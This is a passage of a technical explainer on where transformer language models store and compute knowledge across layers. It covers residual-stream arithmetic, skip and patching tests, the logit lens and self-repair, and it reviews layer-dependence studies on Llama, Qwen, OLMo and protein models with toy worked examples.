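# Where computation and stored knowledge sit across the layers of transformer language models

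## What a layer adds, and what it means for knowledge to sit somewhere

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all of the well-known ones are transformers, a 2017 design in which a stack of similar layers processes the text one after another. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B has 32 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80. A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. A trained model will complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", so its weights must encode that fact. Researchers have spent years trying to find out whether such a fact is stored in one layer, in a separable group of parts, or in small portions across the whole stack. The answer depends on how much the layers build on one another's results and on what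 it means for a fact to be stored in a particular place.

### The running sum

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each token, and from then on keeps one running vector for every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this running vector. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

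A layer changes the stream in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for every token up to that point, uses these weights to mix vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weighting. The second step is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network), which many researchers regard as the model's memory for facts. It multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, typically expanding it to about four times as many numbers, passes each of these numbers (the "neurons") through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original width. Because the MLP processes every position separately, only attention can carry what the model has computed at the word "Colosseum" to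 the end of the prompt, where it has to produce "Rome".

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole procedure in three lines. With $h_l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, and counting layers from 0,

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

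The vector $w_l = a_l + m_l$ is everything that layer $l$ adds, and "write" is a handy short name for it. Since each layer only ever adds, the stream that enters layer $l$ is the embedding plus all the earlier writes:

$$h_l = h_0 + w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_{l-1}$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. A final function turns the logits into probabilities. If one ignores the normalisation, the logit of "Rome" is a sum with one term for the embedding and one for each layer. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) spell out this decomposition in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* and use it to trace predictions back to input words.

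Layer 60 receives layer 5's output as directly as layer 59's, and each output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues also point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the entries of the stream by about 100 to 1, so many signals have to share the same entries. Isolating one earlier layer's contribution therefore takes some care.

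The Norm in the formulas makes it harder. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Suppose a stream has two entries, one layer wrote (3, 0), another wrote (0, 4), and the learned constants are all 1. The sum is (3, 4), its root mean square is about 3.54, and the next layer receives (0.85, 1.13). Without the second write, the stream is (3, 0), the root mean square falls to 2.12, and the next layer receives (1.41, 0). The first entry has risen by two thirds, although the write it came from is unchanged. So the stream is a linear sum of writes, but a layer's response to it is not linear, because the effect of one write depends on the size of all the others. Normalization alone is enough to cause this, and attention and the MLP add nonlinear steps of their own. The stream also tends to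 grow with depth, so a write of a given size has less effect in late layers than in early ones.

### Skipping, patching and the logit lens

Skipping a layer is one of three basic tools for finding out what it contributes. The stream passes on unchanged, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$, which is equivalent to replacing what the layer adds to the stream with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, caution that zero has no special meaning to the model, and that crude removals like this tend to push the model further outside its normal range than substituting a real vector does. Some of the damage from skipping a layer may therefore come from giving later layers an unusual stream, and have little to do with the layer's function.

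Patching avoids part of that problem by replacing an internal vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the output of the MLP in layer 10, and then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved vector in place of the original. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the MLP's output carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. That information need not involve anything the prompts share, such as being in English or asking for a location, because the swap leaves those features unchanged.

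The logit lens reads a model's intermediate state without intervening in the computation. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*: one takes the stream from a middle layer, treats it as the output of the last layer, and looks at which tokens get the highest scores. This takes little compute and often gives plausible guesses that sharpen with depth. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models, and warned that the way a model represents a given feature can drift from layer to layer. If "Rome" doesn't show up at layer 12, the information may be missing, or it may be there in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

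### Direct and total effect

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1 and passes through three layers, with no normalisation. Layer A always adds 2. Layer B adds half of its input. Layer C adds 1 only if its input exceeds 4.

In the full run, A adds 2 to the stream, taking it from 1 to 3. B adds 1.5, which makes 4.5, and since that exceeds 4, C adds 1, bringing the final value to 5.5. The three writes sum to 4.5, which is the total change from start to finish.

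The direct effect of a layer is what its write does by itself, with the other layers' writes held fixed. Strike out A's 2 but keep the 1.5 and the 1, and the end value drops by 2. So the direct effects here are simply the writes. The total effect is what changes when the layer goes missing and all later layers recompute, and for that one has to run the model again:

| Run | After A | After B | After C | Loss against the full run |
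|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | |
| Without A | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Without B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Without C | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The losses sum to 7.5, but the stream rose by only 4.5. The extra 3 comes from counting some writes more than once. Without A, layer B writes 0.5 instead of 1.5, so one unit of B's write counts toward both A's total and B's own. C's single unit counts toward all three totals, because removing any one of the layers removes it. Total effects are therefore not shares of a whole, and dividing 4 by 7.5 to conclude that A is responsible for 53% of the result would be a mistake.

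The same distinction applies to one layer's effect on another. Csordás and colleagues measure this effect in two ways. In one experiment, they remove an earlier layer's write from a later layer's input and leave everything in between unchanged. In the other, they skip the earlier layer and let the layers in between change as a result. In the toy stream, removing A's write from C's input lowers that input from 4.5 to 2.5, while skipping A lowers it to 1.5. C stops firing either way. If its threshold were 2 instead of 4, C would keep firing in the first experiment and stop in the second, so the two experiments would lead to opposite conclusions about whether C depends on A.

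A layer's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect, although this never happens in the toy stream. Skipping a layer removes its write and may disrupt later layers, but later layers can also compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, which tested Chinchilla 7B on prompts that call for factual recall. They measured how strongly each layer's write favoured the model's top answer, and how far the answer's logit fell when they replaced that write with one from a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the write's direct contribution. When they knocked out an attention step, another one a few layers up often pushed harder for the same answer, while late MLPs that normally reduce the top answer's logit reduced it less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, it made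 up for about 70% of the loss.

The toy stream reproduces the effect if C adds 1 only when its input is 4 or less. The full run then ends at 4.5, with C inactive. Without B, C's input is 3, so C adds 1 and the result is 4. Removing B lowers the result by only 0.5 even though B added 1.5, so judging B by its total effect would badly underrate it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this kind of compensation in ordinary text, removing one attention head at a time from models of several families. They found it in many later layers, though it was incomplete and varied wildly from token to token. As an example, they describe a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token but whose removal costs only 0.2. The missing 0.3 is self-repair. Some of it comes from no active backup at all. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream,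 so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything that is left gets bigger. For a head with nothing after it but that normalisation, they derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal. Put in a ratio of 1.02, an original logit of 15 (an invented figure) and a lost direct effect of 0.5, and the result is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A rescaling of 2% would be enough to hide more than half of what the head did. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair they saw to this mechanism.

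Analysts commonly handle the problem by freezing the normalisation factor at its value from the full run, which makes the logits additive again. Studies disagree somewhat about how much this distorts the results. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared logit-lens-style readings with direct effects measured by patching and found largely similar results that differed mainly in magnitude. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) then showed that GPT-2 Small can be trained to work without normalisation, which made an exact comparison possible. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in the original GPT-2 Small, the frozen-factor estimate of an attention head's direct effect differs from the measured effect by 49% on average, while in the version without normalisation the error is zero. Such estimates are probably good enough to identify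 the heads that matter most, but they are a poor basis for saying that one head matters 20% more than another.

### Localised, distributed, redundant, modular

Papers differ in how they define the terms for where a model stores something. Here, a fact or ability is *localised* if one component, or a narrow band of neighbouring layers, holds it. It is *distributed* if parts in many layers hold it jointly and none is enough alone. It is *redundant* if the model can obtain it from any of two or more sets of parts. It is *modular* if removing certain parts harms it but spares other functions, wherever those parts are in the stack.

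Distributed and redundant storage both involve several places, but they respond to experiments in opposite ways. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, spoiling either one by swapping in a vector from a different prompt breaks the behaviour, so both appear important. Restoring the good vector for A alone in a spoiled run achieves nothing, because B is still bad. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one rescues the behaviour, while spoiling either one does no harm because the other takes over. Spoiling therefore tests whether a part is necessary, restoring tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other. Skipping a layer is a test of necessity, so if a fact had two complete copies in different layers, skipping either layer alone would have no effect and neither would appear to matter.

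Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, in which A and B each contribute a portion and removing either one loses part of the result. They also show how the either-or case affects the usual search for a "circuit", a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour on its own. Because the search looks for the smallest such set, it tends to keep one of two interchangeable branches and discard the other. Their experiments suggest that the either-or arrangement typically links backup paths for the same function. Finding a component that is sufficient for a fact therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

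Whether a function is modular is a separate question from where it is located. If a model needs three neurons, in layers 5, 14 and 27, to recall capital cities, and no other task uses them, then deleting those neurons removes only that ability. The function is modular even though it spans more than twenty layers. Skipping all of layer 14, however, would disrupt recall of capitals along with every other task that relies on a neuron in that layer. An experimenter who only removed whole layers would see general damage and wrongly conclude that there was no module. Conversely, a single layer can hold a fact in neurons that grammar also depends on. The fact is then localised, but removing it would also damage grammar.

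### Four questions about location

The question "Where is this fact?" combines at least four questions. A small invented circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", makes them easier to separate. In layer 0, an attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In layer 1, a single neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters for this completion.

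The neuron's weights hold the fact. Its input weights pick out the pair of words, and its output weights point to "Prize". The head contains nothing about prizes and would copy any other preceding word just as well.

Both layers must process the input before the model can use the fact, because without the head the neuron never receives "Nobel". Patching a spoiled vector into a good run therefore identifies both the head and the neuron. Restoring good vectors in a spoiled run identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's good output already includes the effect of everything below it. Someone who skipped layer 0, lost the answer and inferred that layer 0 stores it would have mistaken a layer that supplies the neuron's input for one that stores the fact.

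One can decode the fact after layer 1 and after nearly every later layer. Because what layer 1 writes stays in the sum, a logit lens on a 40-layer version of this model could show "Prize" from layer 1 to layer 39, although the last 38 layers added nothing to it.

Changing the weights in any of several places could alter the answer. One could edit the neuron, retrain the head to copy something else, or have a layer near the top add a strong push towards "Treaty" whenever "Nobel Peace" occurs. All three edits would change the model's output, but only the first touches the weights that hold the fact. Finding those weights doesn't guarantee an effective edit either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that even a mechanism that researchers have confirmed by intervention may not give reliable control over the behaviour, and they name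 self-repair as one reason. If a second neuron in layer 6 acted as a backup for the pair "Nobel Peace", deleting the first might not change the answer.

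## Skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues found that, across 132 open models, transformers with more layers tend to score better on benchmarks, even after controlling for the width of the residual stream and the MLPs. The later layers of a deeper model may build on the results of earlier ones, computing things a shallower model has too few layers to compute. But a deeper model could also be doing the same work in smaller steps. Skipping a layer should help distinguish these explanations, because if later layers build on its output, what they write to the residual stream should change substantially without it.

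Csordás and colleagues took most of their measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that removing or reordering layers harmed it more than other abilities, and because a multi-step problem should need layers that build on each other.

### How large the writes are

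Before skipping anything, they compared each write with the stream that the layer reads:

$$\frac{\lVert w_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This ratio should fall with depth. In an untrained model, every attention step and every MLP produces output of about the same length, because normalisation gives them all inputs of the same size, while the stream grows as these outputs are added to it. If every write had length 1 and were at right angles to everything before it, the stream would have length 2 after four writes and length 8 after 64, so the ratio for the next write would fall from a half to an eighth. Training could offset this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most developers use weight decay, which discourages large weights by pulling them towards zero.

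In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is steepest for the attention steps. Accumulation alone would produce a gradual decline, so the sudden drop suggests that the layers start doing something different about halfway through the model. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 show a similar drop.

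The direction of the writes changes at the same depth. Csordás and colleagues measured it with the cosine between a write and the stream it joins:

$$\cos(w_l, h_l) = \frac{w_l \cdot h_l}{\lVert w_l \rVert \, \lVert h_l \rVert}$$

A cosine near zero means that the layer adds something in a new direction. A negative cosine can be read as the layer erasing what the stream already holds, and a positive one as the layer strengthening it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine starts near zero, is mostly positive for a short early stretch, and then stays largely negative until around the middle, where it turns positive. On this reading, the lower layers keep rewriting the stream and the upper ones mostly reinforce it.

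That reading is rough, as they admit in a footnote. If a layer erases one feature and adds another in the same write, the cosine reflects only the erasure. The change of sign could also be real but describe only a small part of what the layers write. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found the writes nearly at right angles to the stream at every depth. With a cosine of 0.1, only a hundredth of the write's squared length lies along the stream. Lombardo and colleagues averaged the cosine's absolute value, so their figures can't show whether the sign changes in their models too.

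They also report that writes get longer with depth, by up to ten times in the last phase of the model. This is compatible with the finding in Llama because they measured absolute length. A write can get longer while its share of the stream shrinks, if the stream grows faster.

### The skip test

The size of a write doesn't reveal whether any later layer uses it. For that, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt through the model and saved the stream at every layer. They then ran the same prompt again with one layer $s$ skipped, let all the later layers recompute, and saved the stream once more. For every later layer $l$ they took the difference between its two writes and divided by the length of the original one. If $\bar w_l$ is what layer $l$ writes when layer $s$ is missing, the effect of $s$ on $l$ is

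$$E(s,l) = \frac{\lVert w_l - \bar w_l \rVert}{\lVert w_l \rVert}$$

The value is 0 if layer $l$ writes exactly what it wrote before, and 1 if the change is as large as the original write, for example when the layer now writes nothing.

In the three-layer toy stream from the previous section, layer B writes 1.5 in the full run and 0.5 when layer A is skipped, so A's effect on B is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Layer C writes 1 in the full run and 0 without A, so A's effect on C is 1. These are total effects, since the change in C includes any change caused by B's different output.

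The formula gives one value for each token in a prompt. Csordás and colleagues kept only the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because the model may need some late layers only rarely, when a problem requires a long chain of steps, and an average would hide those cases. For example, if skipping a layer changes a later write by 5% at 999 tokens and by 90% at one, the average is 5.1% and the maximum is 90%.

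Because each value is the largest effect in the sample, low values are more convincing than high ones. A low value means that every effect in the sample is small, which strongly supports the claim that the two layers hardly interact on those 10 problems. A high value is harder to interpret. It could come from a strong dependence at every token, from a single odd token, or from a token where the later layer normally writes almost nothing, so that a trivial change gives a large ratio. The maps also cut off every value at 1, so two pairs of layers can look equally bright even if one interaction is constant and the other happens once.

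### What the upper half does for the current token

The results form a triangular map with a cell for each pair of an earlier and a later layer. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what many later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half barely changed what the layers above it wrote.

In the same runs, the researchers also compared the model's output probabilities with and without each layer, again taking the largest change. By this measure, skipping a late layer still changes the prediction about as much as skipping an early one. They conclude that the layers in the second half do important work largely independently of one another, each adjusting the next-token probabilities based on what the first half has added to the residual stream.

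Some of this independence follows from the size of the writes. Each layer normalises the length of the stream before reading it, so a missing write affects the layer only by changing the stream's direction. Deleting a write at right angles to the stream it joined turns the next layer's input by 45 degrees if the write is as long as that stream, but by less than 6 degrees if it is a tenth as long. Late writes are short relative to the stream, so deleting them would change the output of later layers less even if those layers read from them in the same way. The skip test and the size measurements are therefore not fully independent evidence.

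McGrath and colleagues measured something different when they found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, which may explain why their finding also seems to conflict with this result. They looked at how far a write pushes towards one particular answer, while $E(s,l)$ weighs all directions equally. A change of a few percent in a write's length can matter a lot for the answer if it points the right way, but it would hardly show on the map.

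### What later tokens take from earlier ones

What a layer writes at one token can affect later tokens through attention. To isolate this effect, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text and skipped the layer only for tokens up to that position. All 80 layers ran normally on later tokens, and the researchers recorded changes only there, so any change must have come from the earlier part of the text.

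The contrast between the halves is much starker here. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changes anything at later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. It also affects the predictions of later tokens much less than skipping a layer in the first half. (The paper's abstract mentions a smaller effect on "output predictions", which is true for later tokens but not for the current one.) When the model reads "Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more", the information about the 3 that is needed at the end of the problem seems to be in place by the middle layers. The upper layers at that token mostly help predict the next word.

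The architecture accounts for part of the decline. Later tokens can use a layer's output only through the layers above it. The highest layer has none above it, and layer 70 has only nine. But layer 45 still has 34, so a shortage of higher layers can't explain a decline that starts around the middle.

From about the same depth, the middle of the model, the logit lens's distribution also moves quickly towards the model's final one, and its five likeliest tokens increasingly match the final five. Csordás and colleagues take this as further support for the idea that the second half refines a prediction. Results from Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the logit lens is unreliable evidence for this, at least in their own models. They trained a small correction for each layer that translates its residual stream into the last layer's format. Over a middle stretch averaging about 59% of the models'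 depth, the share of positions where the corrected lens ranked the final token first rose to roughly 56%, while the plain logit lens reached only 3 to 10%. A sudden improvement in the logit lens may therefore only mean that an existing prediction has become readable.

The maps don't settle where facts are stored. Suppose an MLP in layer 60 stored the link between the Colosseum and Rome, and raised the logit of "Rome" at the last word of "The Colosseum is in the city of". Skipping layer 60 would change the current prediction but have little effect on the layers above it or on later tokens. It would have the same effects if the MLP only sharpened a guess from layer 30. The skip test identifies which layers' outputs other layers use, and a layer can store a fact even if no other layer uses its output.

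The pattern varies between models. It appears in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and in the 70B version that Meta tuned to follow instructions, where every layer matters somewhat more to later tokens but the two halves still differ clearly. Csordás and colleagues included the OLMo 2 family in the NeurIPS version of their paper. The effect is weaker in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, and Qwen 3 32B departs from the pattern. Its early layers seem not to use one another's results from previous tokens at all. They only store information in the stream, and from around layer 40 the model draws on all of it at once.

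### Taking one write out of one input

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether layer $l$ directly uses what layer $s$ adds to the residual stream. They removed that contribution from the input of layer $l$ alone and compared what layer $l$ then added with what it added originally.

Their formula for this step doesn't match their description. In prose they remove the earlier layer's contribution, but the formula they print replaces $h_l$ with $h_l - h_s$, and $h_s$ is the whole stream as it enters layer $s$. Written out as a sum of writes,

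$$h_l - h_s = w_s + w_{s+1} + \dots + w_{l-1}$$

This removes everything that came before layer $s$ and keeps the write of $s$ itself. In the toy stream, 3 enters layer B and 4.5 enters layer C. Subtracting 3 from 4.5 leaves 1.5, which is exactly B's write, the one thing that should have gone. The operation that fits the description is

$$\bar h_l = h_l - (h_{s+1} - h_s) = h_l - w_s$$

and it gives C an input of 3. The printed version is probably a slip of notation, since the rest of the passage makes sense only with the second formula. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same test later and wrote the subtraction in this second form.

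When the researchers counted only effects on later tokens, the map showed a sparse set of bright spots. Each marks a pair of layers in which one reads directly what the other wrote at an earlier token. Csordás and colleagues suggest that such pairs belong to mechanisms like induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Anna Kowalski" and later says "Anna" again, a head in one layer has already marked the token "Kowalski" as the one that followed "Anna". A head in a higher layer finds that mark and raises the probability of "Kowalski". The two layers are often not adjacent, and they don't need to be, because the mark stays in the residual stream. In Qwen 3 32B, the same test revealed a single layer that collects most of what many earlier layers wrote and moves it to later tokens.

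The test covers one pair of layers at a time, so it would miss a layer that responds only when the outputs of two earlier layers are both missing. Detecting that would require experiments on three or more layers together.

### Harder problems and deeper models

Answering "In which country was the author of *Dracula* born?" takes two steps, or hops, because one has to find the author before looking up the birthplace. Within a single pass through the model, the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first to use its result. If models solve such questions step by step, questions with more hops should use the upper layers more.

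To test this, Csordás and colleagues condensed their measurements into a depth score. With $e_l$ for the importance of layer $l$, the score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

If three layers have importances of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 1.5. If the order is reversed, the score is 2.5. Importance here means the layer's largest effect on later tokens, either on the writes of later layers or on the output probabilities. The researchers computed the score on 20 random examples for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of questions with a known number of hops, and for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition problems. The score didn't rise with the number of hops or the difficulty.

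They looked for the same thing in individual prompts, mainly with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For each token and each layer, they replaced the token's stream with an average one that carries no specific information, and measured how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every number in the prompt affected the answer up to the middle of the model and hardly at all after it. Numbers from later steps of the calculation did not stay important into later layers, although they should have if the model had been working through the steps in order. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but there too the prompt's tokens had lost their influence by the second half of the model.

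These are null results from small samples, and the depth score counts only effects on later tokens. If the upper layers carry out the second hop at the position where the model is about to answer, their work affects the current prediction but not the score. The test therefore gives good reason to doubt that harder problems send more information upwards from one token to the next, but it is weaker evidence that models never take steps in sequence.

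Csordás and colleagues found that transformers with 244 million parameters, trained from scratch on arithmetic, used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect grew when they trained the models to predict only the answers and not the questions, whose wording and numbers are unpredictable. Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic changed little beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't require a fixed depth of processing. That fixed depth may come from training on general text, where much of a model's computation goes into spreading probability over many plausible continuations, but the researchers inspected only a handful of examples and treat this part as exploratory.

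Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers), with a deeper one, Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). For each of the 1,344 pairings of a layer in one with a layer in the other, they trained a linear map, a matrix that predicts the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at about the same relative depth, so a layer a third of the way up one model matched a layer a third of the way up the other. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of them should have had no good match in the smaller model. The researchers conclude that the deeper model is more or less a stretched version of the shallow one.

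The diagonal is good evidence that both models pass through similar stages in a similar order, but weaker evidence that the larger one computes nothing new, because the researchers measured the error relative to the length of the entire stream. A new result that takes up a small part of the stream would barely change that number, however useful it was. They also tested only this pair of models, which already took 80 days of GPU time. The stretching may also be uneven. In the Qwen 2.5 family, Lombardo and colleagues found that about nine tenths of each added layer goes to the middle phase, while the opening and closing phases stay nearly the same length. They interpret the middle phase as the model narrowing down candidates for the next token. Their evidence for these phases is only correlational, without any intervention.

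### Ten prompts and a damaged stream

The study took a maximum to catch layers that matter only occasionally, but with just ten problems it would very likely have missed a layer that matters in one problem out of a thousand. All ten were also maths problems of one type. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that the use of depth varies greatly with the task, metric and model, which is a reason not to apply the maps to other tasks, such as recalling facts, without a separate test.

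Skipping a layer also gives the later layers an unusual residual stream as input, which probably inflates the measured effects of early layers more than those of late ones. An early layer's output makes up a larger share of the stream, so removing it leaves the stream further from normal, and more layers then process the altered stream. Some of the difference between the two halves of the model could therefore be an artefact. Replacing a layer's output with its output from a different prompt, instead of removing it, would show how much of the difference remains.

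### Other models, proteins and generated text

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated most of these measurements on Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They again found that layers in the second half have much less influence on later layers, at every size. They also put numbers on "effective depth", the point up to which a model builds features before it turns to refining its prediction. They located this point in three ways: where the cosine between write and stream turns positive, where the logit lens has closed half of its largest distance from the final prediction, and where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final ones by more than 30%. Their results on GSM8K for the models without instruction tuning, counting layers from 0 and with the share of the total depth in brackets, are:

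| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Half the distance closed | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 28 | 11 (0.43) | 23 (0.86) | 24 (0.89) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 30 (0.65) | 40 (0.85) | 45 (0.96) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 57 (0.91) | 59 (0.94) |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the share stays about the same as models grow. This is roughly true, although the cosine column runs from 0.43 to 0.73. The spread across each row is just as important. The 32B model has 17 or 4 layers left after its turning point, depending on the criterion, so a claim that a model "wastes half its layers" is incomplete without the measure used.

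Hu and colleagues compared everyday sentence completion, GSM8K and problems from a 2024 high-school mathematics contest. The turning points hardly moved, and harder tasks made no consistent difference to them. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than the models they started from. Hu and colleagues infer that such models reason better because they produce more tokens, not because they do more at each token. They acknowledge that their measures are unstable. For example, the distance criterion puts the turning point of the smallest of these reasoning models at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

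The pattern also appears in protein language models, which are transformers that read chains of amino acids instead of words. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the skip test on 26 of these models from seven families. Many of the models fill in hidden positions anywhere in the chain instead of reading from left to right, so there are no "later tokens" to measure. The researchers hid 15% of the positions, skipped a layer at randomly selected positions, and measured the effect on the hidden positions where the layer was not skipped. Skipping late layers again had little effect on these other positions. In the ESM2 family, this was visible in a model with 35 million parameters and became clearer as the models got larger. At 15 billion parameters, a large part of the second half of the layers made little difference.

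Some protein models are exceptions. In ESM3, which trains on protein structure and function as well as sequence, the earliest layers have the weakest effects. In ProGen3, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the imbalance doesn't grow with size. All the model families that fill in hidden positions also have a group of early layers with weak effects, somewhat like the early layers of Qwen 3 32B. Weak late layers are therefore more common than strong early ones.

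In all these experiments the models read finished text, whereas Zhang and colleagues skipped layers while Qwen3-8B wrote its own solutions to 10 GSM8K questions. Layers in the middle of the stack had the largest effects, and those at both ends had weaker ones. Csordás and colleagues had found the entire first half influential in a Qwen 3 model of the same size. The model is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the way Zhang and colleagues summarised their results may. They averaged each layer's writes over all tokens before comparing the runs, so changes in opposite directions cancel out and rare ones nearly vanish.

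In another run, Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer only while the model read the question and restored it for the answer. This is the closest match to the test on later tokens, and the middle layers again had the most influence on what followed. The same general pattern held in four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. However, Zhang and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues and Siji and colleagues, deleted writes without replacing them, so none of the three replications shows how much of the effect comes from the damage to the stream.

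## What layers compute only together in Pythia, OLMo and Amber

The skip test covers only pairs of layers, so *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measures what groups of two to six neighbouring layers compute only together. It also tracks this joint computation through training to find out whether models learn this dependence between layers.

### The connected component

Take two layers, $i$ and a later one $j$, and let $w_j(h)$ be what layer $j$ writes when it receives the stream $h$. If layer $i$ runs first, layer $j$ receives $h + w_i(h)$ instead. The difference that layer $i$ makes to layer $j$ is

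$$\delta_{ij}(h) = w_j(h + w_i(h)) - w_j(h)$$

If this is zero, layer $j$ writes the same thing with or without layer $i$.

One can get the same quantity by comparing whole runs. Let $F^S(h)$ be the stream after running only the layers in the set $S$, in their usual order, and skipping the rest. With both layers the result is $h + w_i(h) + w_j(h + w_i(h))$, with one layer it is $h + w_i(h)$ or $h + w_j(h)$, and with neither it is $h$. Therefore

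$$F^{\{i,j\}} - F^{\{i\}} - F^{\{j\}} + F^{\emptyset} = \delta_{ij}$$

Kim and Lim call this the connected component of the two layers, $U_{\{i,j\}}$. For three layers, one starts from the full run and subtracts the three runs with two layers. That takes out the single-layer effects once too often, so one adds the single-layer runs back and finally subtracts the untouched input:

$$U_{\{1,2,3\}} = F^{\{1,2,3\}} - (F^{\{1,2\}} + F^{\{1,3\}} + F^{\{2,3\}}) + (F^{\{1\}} + F^{\{2\}} + F^{\{3\}}) - F^{\emptyset}$$

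This is the inclusion–exclusion rule from combinatorics. For any set $T$ of layers it reads

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|} F^S(h)$$

and the number of layers in $T$ is the "order" of the component.

In the toy stream (start at 1, A adds 2, B adds half its input, C adds 1 above 4), the eight possible runs give:

| Layers that run | End value | Connected component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
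| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 4.5 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 5.5 | 1 |

The component of A and B is 4.5 − 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 1, because B adds 1.5 after A and only 0.5 without it. The component of all three layers is 5.5 − 9 + 5.5 − 1 = 1, which is the amount C adds. Neither A nor B alone can raise the stream above 4, so the A–C and B–C components are both 0, and someone who computed only pairs would conclude that C doesn't depend on any other layer. The components in the table add up to 4.5, the rise from 1 to 5.5, whereas the total effects from skipping each layer added up to 7.5.

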